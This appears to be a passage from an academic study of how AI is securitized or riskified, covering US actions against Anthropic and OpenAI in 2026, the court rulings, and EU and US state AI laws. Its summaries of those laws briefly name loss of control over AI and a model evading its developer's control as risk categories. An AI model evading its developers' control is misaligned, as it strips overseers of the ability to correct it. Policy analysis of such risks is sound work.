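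The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported on 30 June that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Anthropic would cooperate with the government on an AI protocol. The controls therefore seem more likely to have ended through negotiation than because an emergency had passed.

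### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners instead of the public. It had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of government vetting of access to be "the long-term default".

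The officials cited no law, and they did not need legal authority to make a request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

So there was formally no measure to test, but Floyd's account of warnings gives a reason to look further. She argues that a government need not carry out its threat if the person it warns changes their behaviour. OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a competitor's models off the market. In July Kessler said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

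It is hard to prove that fear of those tools explains OpenAI's decision. The company said cooperating was the best way to get a wider release, and it had many other reasons to stay on good terms with the US government. But if the threat did influence the decision, a search for emergency orders would not find it.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The longest dispute began earlier, over the US military's use of Anthropic's Claude models. The military first used them in operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), which reprints a court order. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, told his department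 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump and Hegseth announced that every federal agency would stop using the company's products and that defence contractors could no longer do business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website.

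On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label intended for adversaries who might sabotage American systems. No American company had received it before. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the department's reasons in a memorandum. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the later appeal ruling, says that Michael cited the refusal itself, Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and weights, and an executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation. According to media reports, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make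 its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

Hegseth had used two statutes, and different courts review decisions under each, as Mayer Brown explained in March. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on 26 March. On 8 April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026).

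The final rulings also went in opposite directions. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under the narrower law and found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim".

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The dispute was largely about the word "manipulate". Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a supply chain risk includes the danger that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, because the definition concerns a company's actions and not its reasons for them. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that the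 company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as meaning something hostile and deceptive, because the same passage of the statute lists acts such as "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

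The two rulings conflict less on the law than they seem to, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute. But the courts disagree about the government's motive. The California court found that the government had punished speech, while the D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

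Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In the Lawfare article *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's words point to different threats. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation was still in force when Morse wrote on 20 November.

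The Pentagon had reason to worry about depending on a system that its supplier can change, and a government may choose its suppliers. But it could have acted on that concern by ending the contract. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out that the department invoked a rarely used law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The department also let Anthropic respond only after excluding it, which the D.C. Circuit accepted because of the need for speed. According to the majority, Hegseth preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining each use of Claude. The designation therefore skipped normal steps and put security ahead of cost. The judges split on whether it also stretched a rule.

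### When the company that warns becomes the threat

Anthropic had long warned that AI could be dangerous, and in 2026 the US government used security powers against the company twice. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted the use of its models too much, whereas the Commerce Department thought its safeguards against foreign misuse were too weak.

Neither measure shows that the government had accepted Anthropic's view of AI. The Pentagon presented the military's freedom to use AI as the thing to be protected and a supplier that set conditions as the threat, which is the opposite of treating the technology as the danger. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the administration defended the designation in court on 19 May while working out how to adopt Mythos against cyber threats.

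The June order is closer to what Anthropic had warned about, because it concerned what a model could do in the wrong hands. Anthropic's April announcement had helped put that danger on the government's agenda. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a "transparent, fair, clear" process in law and instead received a private letter.

Floyd distinguishes a securitizing *request*, which anyone can make by asking the authorities to treat something as a threat, from a securitizing *move*, which can come only from those able to act on the threat or order others to. A company that asks for security measures cannot control how the government uses the idea or whom it treats as a threat.

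Whether the designation was retaliation mattered a great deal in court, but it matters less in Floyd's theory. She argues that officials who declare a threat for their own benefit still securitize it, as long as they act and cite the threat as their reason. A researcher could therefore count the designation as a successful securitization of Anthropic even if a judge found that it was a pretext. This seems right as a description, but it is a good reason not to judge the amount of danger by the number of security measures.

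### A licensing system or ordinary administration?

Each case can be set against the four questions:

| Measure | Stretches a rule? | Skips a normal step? | Secret? | Overrides other goods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, from 2022 | Somewhat, at first | Yes, as Congress allowed | Letters only | Less since 2025 |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | No | No | Tests and framework | No |
| Fable and Mythos order, 12 June 2026 | Yes | Yes, though officials say none was required | Yes | Yes |
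| GPT-5.6 request, June 2026 | No formal order | Hard to say | Partly | For about two weeks |
| Supply-chain designation, March 2026 | Judges disagree | Yes | No | Yes |

Adam Conner thinks the cases should be judged together. In Lawfare he calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and he expands on the argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that no single step created the system, but the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who may use it early and when it may be released to the public. Conner considers the programme voluntary "in name only" because OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

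Conner works for a progressive think tank, and his examples of possible abuse show that he has little trust in President Trump. But some people on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had really established an involuntary preapproval regime, and that events since the order had confirmed this.

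The opposite reading is that officials were doing their ordinary jobs with powers they already had. Commerce sends is-informed letters fairly regularly, the Pentagon chooses its suppliers, and requests to companies are not binding. The CSIS article supports this reading of the executive order, but it appeared before the letter of 12 June. After the letter, the Congressional Research Service still described the framework as voluntary, although it suggested that Congress consider how the Anthropic episode might affect companies' compliance.

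The ordinary reading fits the executive order and today's chip controls fairly well. It does not fit the June letter, which applied a familiar tool to a new kind of product and to nearly everyone outside the United States. It also fits the supply-chain designation poorly, since the department had a simpler way to stop buying from Anthropic.

Axios' *AI+ Government* called the arrangement a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual cases without clear rules, which seems more accurate than "licensing". A company that applies for a licence to sell a medicine can normally read the criteria, expect a decision and appeal against it. AI developers had no public equivalent in 2026. Two interventions in one month are also weak evidence of a system, although there could have been more under an unpublished framework.

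If Conner is right, the executive gained a new power over AI by pointing to a security threat, without a new law. This would meet the stricter definitions of securitization better than any speech or poll. It would not fully meet Mark Salter's definition, because he also requires an audience to accept the measures, and the public and Congress had little chance to do so. A licensing law passed openly by Congress would be much weaker evidence of securitization, since many industries need licences without being seen as emergencies.

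If the measures were ordinary administration, AI has become a subject of security policy while remaining within normal politics. Floyd would still count most of them as successful securitizations, but they would fail the 1998 book's rule-breaking test.

The letter of 12 June is the strongest candidate for an extraordinary measure, but its official justification was the danger that foreign military intelligence services might misuse two models. The Pentagon said the danger was an unreliable supplier. The government did not justify either action by saying that AI might escape human control or threaten humanity's survival. It took exceptional steps over who could use AI and on what terms, while continuing to promote the technology.

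## Is AI governed as a risk rather than as a threat?

In 2026 the Trump administration aimed its harshest AI measures at one company. Most government rules for AI look quite different. Legislators in Brussels and several American states require companies to test their models, keep records, publish safety plans or report accidents, and expect them to continue indefinitely. Olaf Corry, who later joined Hobson in criticizing the idea of existential security, argued in 2012 that such policies follow their own logic, which he called *riskification*.

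### Direct causes and conditions of harm

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some security scholars suggested that risk had become the new security. They argued that securitization was spreading because governments were making exceptional measures permanent and using them against hypothetical dangers. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, replied that the politics of risk was a separate kind of speech act from securitization, with its own advantages and dangers.

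In Corry's account, threats are direct causes of harm, while risks are the conditions that make harm possible. An arsonist, for example, is a direct cause of a forest fire. Dry undergrowth, wooden houses among the trees and a fire brigade with only one engine are conditions that help determine whether a spark burns down a town. Catching the arsonist ends the danger from him, but the town has to clear the undergrowth every year because it grows back.

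People who see a threat and people who see a risk favor different responses. *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) quotes Corry's contrast between securitization, which involves a plan "to defend a valued referent object against a threat", and riskification, which involves a plan "to govern the conditions of possibility for harm". A general defending a city tries to stop the enemy outside it, while an engineer managing the city's flood risk works on the city itself, by widening drains and keeping houses off low ground. Corry treats the thing at risk as a *governance object* that people can measure, adjust and make more resilient.

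An emergency ends, at least in principle, with the enemy's defeat, but precaution has no such end point. It leads to what Corry calls "programmes for permanent changes", which include safety margins because nobody knows exactly how much protection is enough. He calls this "second-order" security politics because it addresses the conditions that make the harm possible rather than its immediate cause.

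Morsut and Engen point out that Corry does not identify the actors who riskify an issue. They assume that he has in mind people who work with risk in government and other institutions. Corry also says less than Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde about what an audience has to accept.

### Climate change and the Dutch floods

Corry tested his distinction on climate change by rereading the work of other scholars who had suggested that politicians had securitized it. Climate change presents no enemy to deter and no moment of victory, and many of the policies it calls for, such as stronger dikes, are long programmes that reduce vulnerability. If climate policy contains few emergency measures, Corry's theory suggests that governments may have been treating climate change as a risk, rather than trying and failing to securitize it.

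*Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (Mees and Surian, 2023) is based on 19 national policy documents and interviews with seven policymakers and experts. Mees and Surian found signs of riskification in policy on flooding and other water problems, but not in policy on heat and drought. The same government faced all of these dangers, so the difference probably owes a lot to history. The Dutch have built institutions against floods for generations, and now have a Delta Law, a Delta Commissioner and a fund worth about €1.25 billion a year until 2032. They have nothing comparable for heatwaves.

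Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, compare the logics of threat and risk with ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted their comparison for AI, and it looks roughly like this:

| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the issue | Something will directly harm a valued object and endanger its survival | Conditions exist that could lead to harm to an object that people can govern | People can measure the object, adapt it and change it |
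| What they want done | Defend the object against an outside danger | Govern the object better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit by trading one good against another |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precaution, including safety margins | Trade-offs |

Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A minister who treats it as a threat warns that enemy hackers will use it to shut down the power grid, and orders the company to switch it off. A minister who treats it as a risk points out that power companies run old software and that such models make attacks easier for everybody, and might require tests before release and give the power companies time to repair their systems. A third minister, who treats it as a matter of normal politics, weighs the likely damage against the model's value to users such as programmers,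 and perhaps makes the company liable for any losses.

Risk and normal politics are the hardest to tell apart, because both work through laws, agencies and inspections. The safety margin helps to distinguish them. In normal politics, a government will accept less safety if the benefits are large enough, but a government that treats something as a risk takes precautions and keeps a margin even when nobody can prove that it is necessary.

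### The EU AI Act

People often describe the EU's AI Act of 2024 as "risk-based", and its text uses the word "risk" throughout. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. It leaves most other software unregulated, apart from some duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

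The Act's rules for high-risk uses resemble ordinary product regulation more than the name suggests. "High-risk" is mainly a legal category based on what the software is for. A company that sells such a system has to write technical documentation, run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the legal requirements. It then attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and lifts. The Act requires continuous risk management, which fits Corry's theory. But it also makes trade-offs, as laws for many other products do, by letting companies sell systems whose remaining risks are "acceptable" and allowing small companies to file simpler paperwork.

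Corry's theory fits the chapter on general-purpose models much better. Companies that make the most capable models must identify and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning dangers that could spread widely through society. They must also test their models by trying to make them misbehave, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Nobody has to show that the model has hurt anyone or that an enemy plans to misuse it. Computing power is a condition that makes dangerous abilities more likely, and a threshold that includes some harmless models is a kind of safety margin.

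The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies follow this chapter. The code names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A politician could easily present any of the last three as a threat to survival. The EU instead asks companies to write a safety framework, run evaluations and update both.

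The Act's bans fit riskification less well because they remove a practice instead of managing it. But the EU debated them for about three years, and democracies ban hazardous products without declaring emergencies. Threat language appears mainly in an exception to one of the bans, where it refers to terrorism rather than AI. The exception lets police use live facial recognition in public places for a few purposes, including preventing a terrorist attack.

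The timetable also points to normal politics. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans applied from February 2025, its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and most of its high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. The technical standards were late, and companies had complained about the burden. A government weighing safety against cost can easily justify such a delay, but it would be hard to justify if the government believed it faced an existential threat.

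### The 2023 executive order

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, signed on 30 October 2023, as mainly risk-based. The order dealt with varied dangers, including biotechnology, cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure, mostly through testing, standards and guidance to government agencies. Its best-known provision required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results.

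Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that requiring companies to report test results fits within normal politics, because drug companies and aircraft makers have to do the same. But they see something exceptional in Biden's order as a whole, since it singled AI out from other risks and named national security as one of the things in danger. The order's legal basis adds to the ambiguity, because Biden compelled the reports under the Defense Production Act, a national defence law that Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War.

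President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. Corry describes riskification as long-term and precautionary, and the order's provisions had no natural end date. But because they were created by executive order, the next president was free to revoke them. The Dutch put their flood programme into a law with its own fund partly because a policy with a long-term rationale may not last.

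### California, New York and Illinois

With no comparable federal law, American states have written their own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a textbook case of riskification. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

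The California law is meant to change conditions inside companies that could lead to a catastrophe. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, so that the state learns about failures that have not yet killed anyone, and it protects employees who warn about serious dangers. It does not name a hostile country or give any official the power to stop a model's release.

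New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same day, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

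All three laws contain some ordinary business regulation. The clearest example is the revenue threshold, which exempts small companies from the heaviest duties even though their models could be just as dangerous as those of large companies. Legislators who cared only about catastrophic risk would have little reason to include this exemption. These legislators were also weighing that risk against the costs to start-ups.

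| Rules | What fits riskification | What fits ordinary regulation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Continuous risk management | Conformity assessment, CE mark, simpler paperwork for small companies |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Computing threshold, tests for systemic risks, incident reports | Technical documentation, fines |
| US executive order, 2023 | Reports on very large models and their safety tests | Guidance to agencies and industry |
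| California SB 53 | Frameworks for catastrophic risk, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Revenue threshold, civil penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Revenue threshold, registration, fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits of how developers handle serious risks | Yearly outside audits, as in company accounting |

None of these rules meets the strict definition of securitization. Elected bodies debated the state laws and the AI Act in public, and companies lobbied to weaken them. California and the Commerce Department were both concerned about models that can carry out cyberattacks, but California responded with a public law that applies to every large developer, while the department sent one company a private letter dated 12 June 2026.

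### What the official texts talk about

Two studies have tried to measure whether official language treats AI as a threat or as a risk.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 texts by American officials, experts and journalists. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "threat" and "militarization", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They treated security language and urgent calls to act as signs of threat logic, and mentions of underlying causes, everyday dangers and traditional regulation as signs of risk logic.

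The speakers in this study mostly had risks in mind, rather than threats, when they discussed rules for AI. The study found 1,135 passages about risk and 383 about threat. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. Part of that gap exists because risk was about three times as common as threat. But "regulation" appeared with "risk" more than nine times as often, so the link is stronger than the frequencies alone would produce.

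The clearest contrast was between Biden's order and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the body that warned that China would overtake the United States:

| Share of all codings in the document | Security commission | 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in the commission's report, while risk made up 42.24 per cent of the codings in Biden's order. They suggest that the institution explains much of the difference, since bodies with a defence mandate talk about adversaries and departments that run regulatory programmes talk about risks. Most of their threat-based texts came from Trump's first term and most of their risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call the evidence that the president's party matters inconclusive.

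The comparison is suggestive but narrow. It covers only two documents, and they differ in date and purpose. The article's references list the commission's interim report of 2019, so the documents are almost four years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between. Congress had asked the commission to study national security, so its members could be expected to write about armed forces.

"Militarization" is also an imperfect sign of threat logic. The code was most common in a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, where it made up 43.7 per cent of the codings. Such a report has to describe how armed forces use AI, and a passage about military logistics software does not necessarily treat anything as an existential threat. Two of the 25 texts used neither logic, one of them a speech on AI and sustainable development by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state.

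In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang used a computer to map which words appear near each other in official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

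Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 when two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they never appear apart. For example, two words that each appear in a tenth of the windows, and together in a twentieth, score about 0.54.

Guo and Zhang also counted how many other terms each term connects to. "High risk" had the most connections in the EU texts, "risk" in the American ones, and *anquan* (safety or security) in the Chinese ones. This seems to support the risk account for Europe and the United States. But the most influential terms in the EU network, those linked to other well-connected terms, were "conformity assessment", "notified body" (an organization that inspects products) and "quality management". These terms come from product certification, and much of what they describe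 is ordinary regulation in Corry's sense, even though it is called risk regulation.

The words closest to "safety" can also be used to test this, though Guo and Zhang do not do so themselves. In the EU texts, "risk" was somewhat closer to "safety" (a score of 0.18) than "threat" was (0.14). In the American texts, "risk mitigation" was among the twenty closest terms and "threat" was not. In the Chinese texts, "threat" was among the twenty closest terms to *anquan*, with a score of 0.20, but so were "evaluation", "grading" and "filing", which belong to routine risk management. The Chinese government seems to use the language of threat and the language of risk together.

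These figures call for caution because Guo and Zhang do not give the number of documents, and some of the American results rest on very few words. "Finance" is one of the most influential terms in the American network, yet it occurs only six times in the texts. The AI Act repeatedly uses the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which must account for part of the close link between "safety" and "health" in the EU texts, which scored 0.52. Guo and Zhang also warn that policy texts set out an ideal and that officials may act differently in practice.

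Both studies count terms, but Corry's distinction is about the structure of an argument. A speaker can use the word "risk" while demanding emergency action, or "threat" while proposing a better inspection system.

### One sentence about extinction

The best-known warning about AI shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI is being presented as a risk or as a threat. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement placed this risk alongside other "societal-scale risks" and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

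Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as a threat-based macrosecuritization. They argue that it presents AI as an existential threat to humanity, calls for urgent action, and compares AI with dangers that have led governments to take exceptional measures. The first point is strong, because extinction is an existential danger and humanity is clearly the thing to be protected.

Mentioning extinction does not settle whether the statement presents AI as a threat or a risk, however, because Corry's theory distinguishes the two by how the danger works and what people should do about it. The signatories wrote of extinction "from AI", which makes AI sound like a direct cause, but they described no attacker and no chain of events. A reader could imagine a machine that decides to kill everyone, which would be a direct cause, or companies releasing systems that nobody has properly tested,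 which would be a condition that makes harm possible.

The verb "mitigate" fits a risk better than a threat. It means to reduce, and people who mitigate a danger usually accept that some of it will remain. Someone who wanted to defend humanity against an enemy would more naturally write "stop" or "prevent". The signatories also asked for "a" global priority alongside others, which leaves governments to decide how to divide their attention. A classic securitizing move would put the danger ahead of everything else.

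The statement contains no deadline, no point of no return and no measure that anybody should take, so it is difficult to find the urgent action that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see in it. Mees and Surian list words that typically mark the logics of risk and threat. The statement uses "risk" and "risks", which are on their risk list, and none of the words on their threat list, such as "urgent", "emergency", "survival" and "danger".

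The comparison with nuclear war is the best argument that AI is governed as a threat. Governments have responded to the nuclear danger with secrecy, vast arsenals and leaders who can order an attack within minutes. But they have also introduced hotlines between capitals, inspections and safety devices on warheads, all of which address conditions that might lead to accidental war. They have responded to pandemics in both ways too. Vaccine stockpiles and disease monitoring are precautions, while closing borders overnight is an emergency measure. Comparing AI to either danger shows how much is at stake but does not settle what kind of response follows.

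Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety as risk-based, even though those also mention existential danger to humanity. The main difference from the shorter 2023 statement seems to be that the Dialogues' participants described a remedy, research and international governance, while the 2023 statement gave none. On Corry's criteria, the 2023 statement describes the stakes of a threat but uses a verb associated with risk, so "threat-based" is too definite a label for it. Its brevity was probably part of its appeal, because people who wanted a treaty and people who wanted more safety research could both sign it.

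### Do threat and risk need each other?

Some critics think that this mixture is normal and that Corry separates things that belong together. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, Methmann and Rothe (2012) ask why governments respond to climate change with piecemeal technical measures when speakers describe it in the language of crisis and even apocalypse. They argue that officials need images of catastrophe to justify the everyday management of risk, just as the Christian clergy needed images of the end of the world to guide people's everyday lives.

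AI policy partly follows the same pattern, with warnings of catastrophe followed by reporting requirements. Hundreds of experts warned about extinction in May 2023, and five months later the American president ordered companies to report to the government. California's legislators defined a catastrophe that could kill more than 50 people, then required companies to publish a document on how they manage that risk. Without the warnings of catastrophe, it might have been harder to explain why software companies needed their own law.

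The EU's experience counts against a strong version of the argument. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the May 2023 statement on extinction, and built most of it around discrimination, safety and consumer protection. Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT made such systems famous. Warnings of extinction may help to explain that chapter, but not the rules on hiring software. The order of events in the United States is also weak evidence for it, because officials there were working on AI standards before the statement.

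Another objection is that the boundary between securitization and riskification is unclear. Morsut and Engen use the lockdowns and compulsory masks of the Covid-19 pandemic to illustrate riskification, because the authorities explained these measures openly and people saw them as legitimate. Berling and colleagues use the Danish lockdown as an example of securitization. If competent scholars can put the same kind of measure in opposite categories, the criteria leave too much room for judgement. In this case Berling and colleagues seem to be right. Explaining an emergency measure openly does not make it risk management, and the Danish prime minister named an immediate danger and announced drastic measures for two weeks, which hardly resembles permanent precaution.

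According to Mees and Surian, Diez and colleagues avoid the problem by treating threat and risk as degrees of securitization on one scale. They use "threatification" for the dramatic end, where speakers demand immediate and perhaps military action, and "riskification" for milder cases that officials hand to risk experts. *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) also uses a scale, from normal policymaking to classic securitization.

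A scale suits AI in some ways, since most of the laws combine elements of risk and normal politics. But it also misleadingly implies that a risk policy is a weaker version of an emergency measure. The Dutch flood programme, which costs more than a billion euros a year and will probably outlast any emergency decree, differs from an emergency measure more in method than in strength.

Corry's distinction between riskification and securitization also depends on a narrow view of securitization, in which an issue counts as securitized only if it is used to justify exceptional measures. Floyd drops that requirement. Under her test, officials securitize an issue when they change what they do because of a stated danger. California's law might then count as a successful securitization, and riskification would describe the style of the policy rather than an alternative to securitization. Scholars who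 study security as a routine practice raise a similar doubt, because they do not expect security to look exceptional.

### Can precaution be worse than an emergency?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the risk approach because they think it is easier to sustain and leaves more room for international cooperation, since a government that manages a shared danger does not need an enemy. They would eventually like AI to move from risk management into normal politics. But they warn that talk of risk can spread a vague and constant sense of insecurity through public and private life. They draw on Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster, who studied how governments used the idea of risk in the war on terror. If danger is everywhere and nobody can remove it, insecurity starts to look permanent, and people begin to watch themselves.

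If an emergency doesn't end, its supporters have to explain why, but a reporting duty for AI companies can continue without such an explanation. Officials can lower a computing threshold, ask for more information or extend the duty to smaller companies, and each step will look reasonable compared with the one before. A government that began by asking a handful of companies about their largest models could end up monitoring everyone who trains a model.

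So far the AI laws give little sign of this. They monitor companies more than citizens, their thresholds exclude almost everyone, and the main pressure since 2025 has been to weaken or delay them. The war on terror is also an awkward comparison, because governments used its risk measures to look for dangerous people, while the state AI laws inspect the work of rich corporations. Aviation has operated under permanent precaution for decades without passengers feeling that they are in a state of emergency. The objection would be much stronger if governments tried to manage AI risk by monitoring what people do with AI on their own computers.

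Barquet and colleagues raise almost the opposite concern. They call riskification "no less normatively worrisome" than classic securitization, because it can weaken democracy while attracting far less attention. They used municipal documents, interviews and workshops to study how Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen prepare for climate change. Riskification took different forms across the four cities, but in each it turned a political problem into a technical one. Officials measured, modelled and monitored, often without much urgency, and this may have kept them from considering larger changes.

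A developer can follow a rule of this kind perfectly and still build something it should not have built. California's law mainly requires developers to publish a framework and report accidents on time. They do not have to prove that a model is safe. Whether this is a serious weakness depends on how quickly the danger grows. Risk management works best when people can learn from small failures before a large one happens, so incident reports would be of little use if the first serious loss of control could not be reversed.

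### Why keep the concepts apart?

Corry argues that a separate concept of riskification preserves the precision of the Copenhagen School's idea of securitization, lets analysts see a logic of security they would otherwise miss, and helps explain what normal politics is by providing another contrast to it.

The first reason is persuasive for AI. Using "securitization" for both the letter of 12 June and California's law would hide the differences that matter most to anyone subject to them. A company can read the California law in advance, lobby to amend it and challenge a penalty, but Anthropic could do none of these things before it had to switch off its models.

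The distinction between threat and risk is still useful when the two logics are mixed. Methmann and Rothe had to tell them apart before they could show that apocalyptic language supports risk management. The same applies to an AI law whose sponsors talk about catastrophe but whose clauses require paperwork. With Corry's terms, a researcher can describe the sponsors' speeches as securitization and the clauses as riskification, and then ask whether the speeches were necessary.

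His third reason exposes a gap in the AI debate, because so many of the laws use the word "risk" that it is easy to credit governments with more precaution than they have taken. Europe's rules for the most capable models and the catastrophe provisions in American state laws do treat AI as a source of grave harm that needs permanent safety margins. But much of the rest of the AI Act resembles ordinary product safety law, such as the rules for lifts.

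## Is AI security made by the routine work of professionals?

Didier Bigo, a French political sociologist, argues that police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts and their suppliers turn things into security matters through their ordinary work, by deciding whom to check, what to record and which dangers to group together. He argues that much of what governments do in the name of security, unlike an emergency order or a safety law, has no date, author or text that opponents can attack. Other scholars often call Bigo and his colleagues the Paris School. Applying their approach to AI means studying presidents less and the government laboratories that test models more.

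### The management of unease

Bigo developed his account by studying migration. When his article *Security and Immigration* appeared in 2002, scholars had spent years showing how politicians talked about migrants as a security problem. The talk continued, although many critics had assumed that officials and voters would stop once they understood what they were doing. Bigo argued that it persisted because organizations depended on treating migration as a danger for their budgets, missions and technology, and exposing the rhetoric did not remove those organizations.

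He describes these organizations as a *field*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for a group of people who compete for the same prize, in this case the authority to say what is dangerous. *Security Practices* (2010), an essay Bigo wrote with Balzacq, Basaran and other colleagues, explains that since the 1970s police forces had been working abroad more, against terrorism and organized crime, while armies took on more work at home. Customs officers and police liaison officers, once marginal, gained importance because they worked where police and military work overlapped.

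These services compete for money and missions, but they also exchange information and come to share a view of the enemy as someone hiding among ordinary people. *'Securitization' revisited* calls the result a "security continuum", in which the same officials handle terrorism, drug trafficking, asylum and migration, and treat all four as security problems. Bigo had already complained in *Terrorisme, drogue, immigration* (1993) that such subjects sometimes had little in common except that they appeared close together on the page.

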